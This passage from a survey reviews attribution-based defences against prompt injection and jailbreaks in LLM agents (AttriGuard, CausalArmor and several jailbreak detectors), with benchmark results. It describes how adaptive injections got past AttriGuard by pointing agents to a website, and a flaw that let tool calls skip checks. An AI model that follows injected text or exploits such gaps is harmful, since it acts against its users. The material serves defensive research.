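$$\log P(c\mid H)-\log P(c\mid \tilde H)$$

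This resembles the occlusion score, with weakening in place of a grey square. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.009, the difference is about 4.6, and the retrieved text was probably responsible for the call. A fall to 0.8 gives only 0.12. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard reruns the agent and checks whether it proposes the call again:

1. A language model rewrites the retrieved text. It turns code-like structures into prose and commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for sending it. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
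2. The agent chooses its next action again, using the rewritten text and the same record of its earlier actions.
3. A call with the same function and arguments goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. If the function is missing, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The real run keeps the original text because rewriting can remove useful details. When He and colleagues let an agent act on only the rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, versus 70.6% under the full method.

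AttriGuard was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The table gives percentages and running times for Gemini-2.5 Flash. PromptArmor uses a language model to delete injected instructions. MELON, like AttriGuard, compares the agent's behaviour with a rerun, and CaMeL plans the agent's actions without reading the retrieved text. The adaptive attacker knew the defence and had 200 attempts per case.

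| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attacks succeeding | Adaptive attacks succeeding | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 16.9 | – | 11.5 |
| PromptArmor | 54.4 | 0.5 | 29.5 | 21.1 |
| MELON | 54.4 | 0.3 | 82.0 | 16.6 |
| CaMeL | 38.0 | 0 | – | 165.5 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4 | 0 | 6.6 | 32.4 |

AttriGuard offers the best balance here, though it nearly triples the running time. On Llama-3.3-70B, it doubled the tokens the agent used and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.8% to 54.4%. Long tasks are particularly difficult because every legitimate call has to pass a rerun.

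The adaptive result is encouraging, but the attack succeeded in four of only 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. MELON's 82.0% attack success rate shows that a rerun alone provides little protection. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, because visiting it looked like a reasonable step in the user's task.

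He and colleagues also left out cases where the user lets untrusted text fully determine an action, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. No test of influence can help there, because the user has asked the agent to follow the attacker's text.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Armor*, use a measure closer to ordinary occlusion. They remove the user's request and each piece of untrusted text in turn, and measure how far the probability of the proposed action falls. For an action of $n$ tokens, the support from source $s$ is

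$$S_s=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\log P(c\mid H)-\log P(c\mid H\text{ without }s)\Big]$$

The guardrail compares how strongly the user's request and the untrusted text each support a sensitive action. According to *CausalArmor*, a successful injection produces a shift in dominance, in which a piece of untrusted text replaces the user's request as the decisive support for the action. The aim is to avoid cleaning all retrieved text when most of it is harmless.

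### Influence and permission

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) object in *Influence Is Not Authority* that legitimate actions also depend on retrieved text. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to ask the bank for it. Removing the bank's reply would make the correct transfer much less likely, so a faithful attribution method should give the reply a high score. But the user chose Alice, and the bank's reply doesn't authorise a payment to anyone else.

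They built 24 cases to separate influence from permission. Each case kept the action and the user's permission fixed but moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool's reply. They scored the cases with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, in which a lower score is more suspicious, using Llama and Gemma models. All 24 cases looked more like attacks after the move, and the average score fell by 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma.

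Actions that the user hadn't authorised scored lower still, by an average of 0.53 and 0.46. The measure therefore contains information about attacks, but the harmless move changed it more on average than a real violation did. When the threshold was strict enough to avoid flagging any authorised action, the measure detected only 25% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

AttriGuard's design partly accounts for the objection, because its rewriting is meant to preserve facts such as an account number and weaken only commands. He et al. also acknowledge that causal attribution can't verify content when the user has delegated a decision to it. In Ahad et al.'s matched cases, however, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference is too uncertain to show that AttriGuard treats authorised calls worse, but the results don't show the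 intended advantage for those calls either.

The way AttriGuard selects calls for review helps explain this. Its second language model blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of unauthorised calls and 29.2% of authorised calls skipped that review because the rerun produced exactly the same call.

AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues ran agents through 14 complete tasks. When the retrieved text contained conflicting instructions, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. The authorised outcome rose from 54.3% to 67.1% of runs, though that rise could be chance. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent usually went on to do what the user had asked.

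These runs also exposed a flaw in the tested version. After certain blocks, the next tool calls could go through without the usual check. This happened to 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which produced the unauthorised outcome. A small change to the code fixed the flaw in a controlled test.

The matched cases are artificial, and Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct CausalArmor because the code they needed wasn't available, but the basic objection doesn't depend on the exact figures. Attribution can show that the bank's reply influenced a transfer, but a guardrail also has to check whether the recipient is the one the user chose. Similarly, a person had to judge that the classifier shouldn't use the copyright tag on horse photographs.

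### Looking for jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get a response that the model would normally refuse. Token attribution could separate the harmful request from the text added to make the model comply. *JailNewsBench* (2026) does something similar for fake news. It applies Integrated Gradients to the harm score that a second model assigns to each response, and divides the contributions among the original instruction, the jailbreak text and the news article. Models with larger contributions from the jailbreak text tended to have higher attack success rates. The method helps researchers analyse attacks but doesn't stop them.

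*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses attribution to explain the decisions of a jailbreak detector that monitors attention heads. The output of one head is a sum over the tokens it draws on:

$$o=\sum_j A_j\,W v_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention to token $j$, $v_j$ is the information taken from it, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. The detector's score therefore splits into one contribution per token. A high contribution can come from harmful words or from the attack's template, so it doesn't by itself identify which part is the jailbreak. By that stage, $v_j$ may also include information from other tokens.

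*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) likewise uses saliency to analyse its detector, which places an affirmative instruction before the user's prompt. The instruction's influence on the response differed between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and the difference was larger for the first token than over the first five or ten tokens.

The first token can be a poor target when the attacker controls how the response begins. If a model would start its answer with "The" with or without an attack, the gradient of that token's probability would reveal little about what caused the harmful text that follows. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) addresses this in models that read both images and text by computing gradients from the model's hidden state instead. The defence then masks the image tokens with the most influence. On two recent jailbreaks, UltraBreak and JPS, masking based on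 either kind of gradient substantially reduced the attack success rate, and the hidden-state version consistently worked better.
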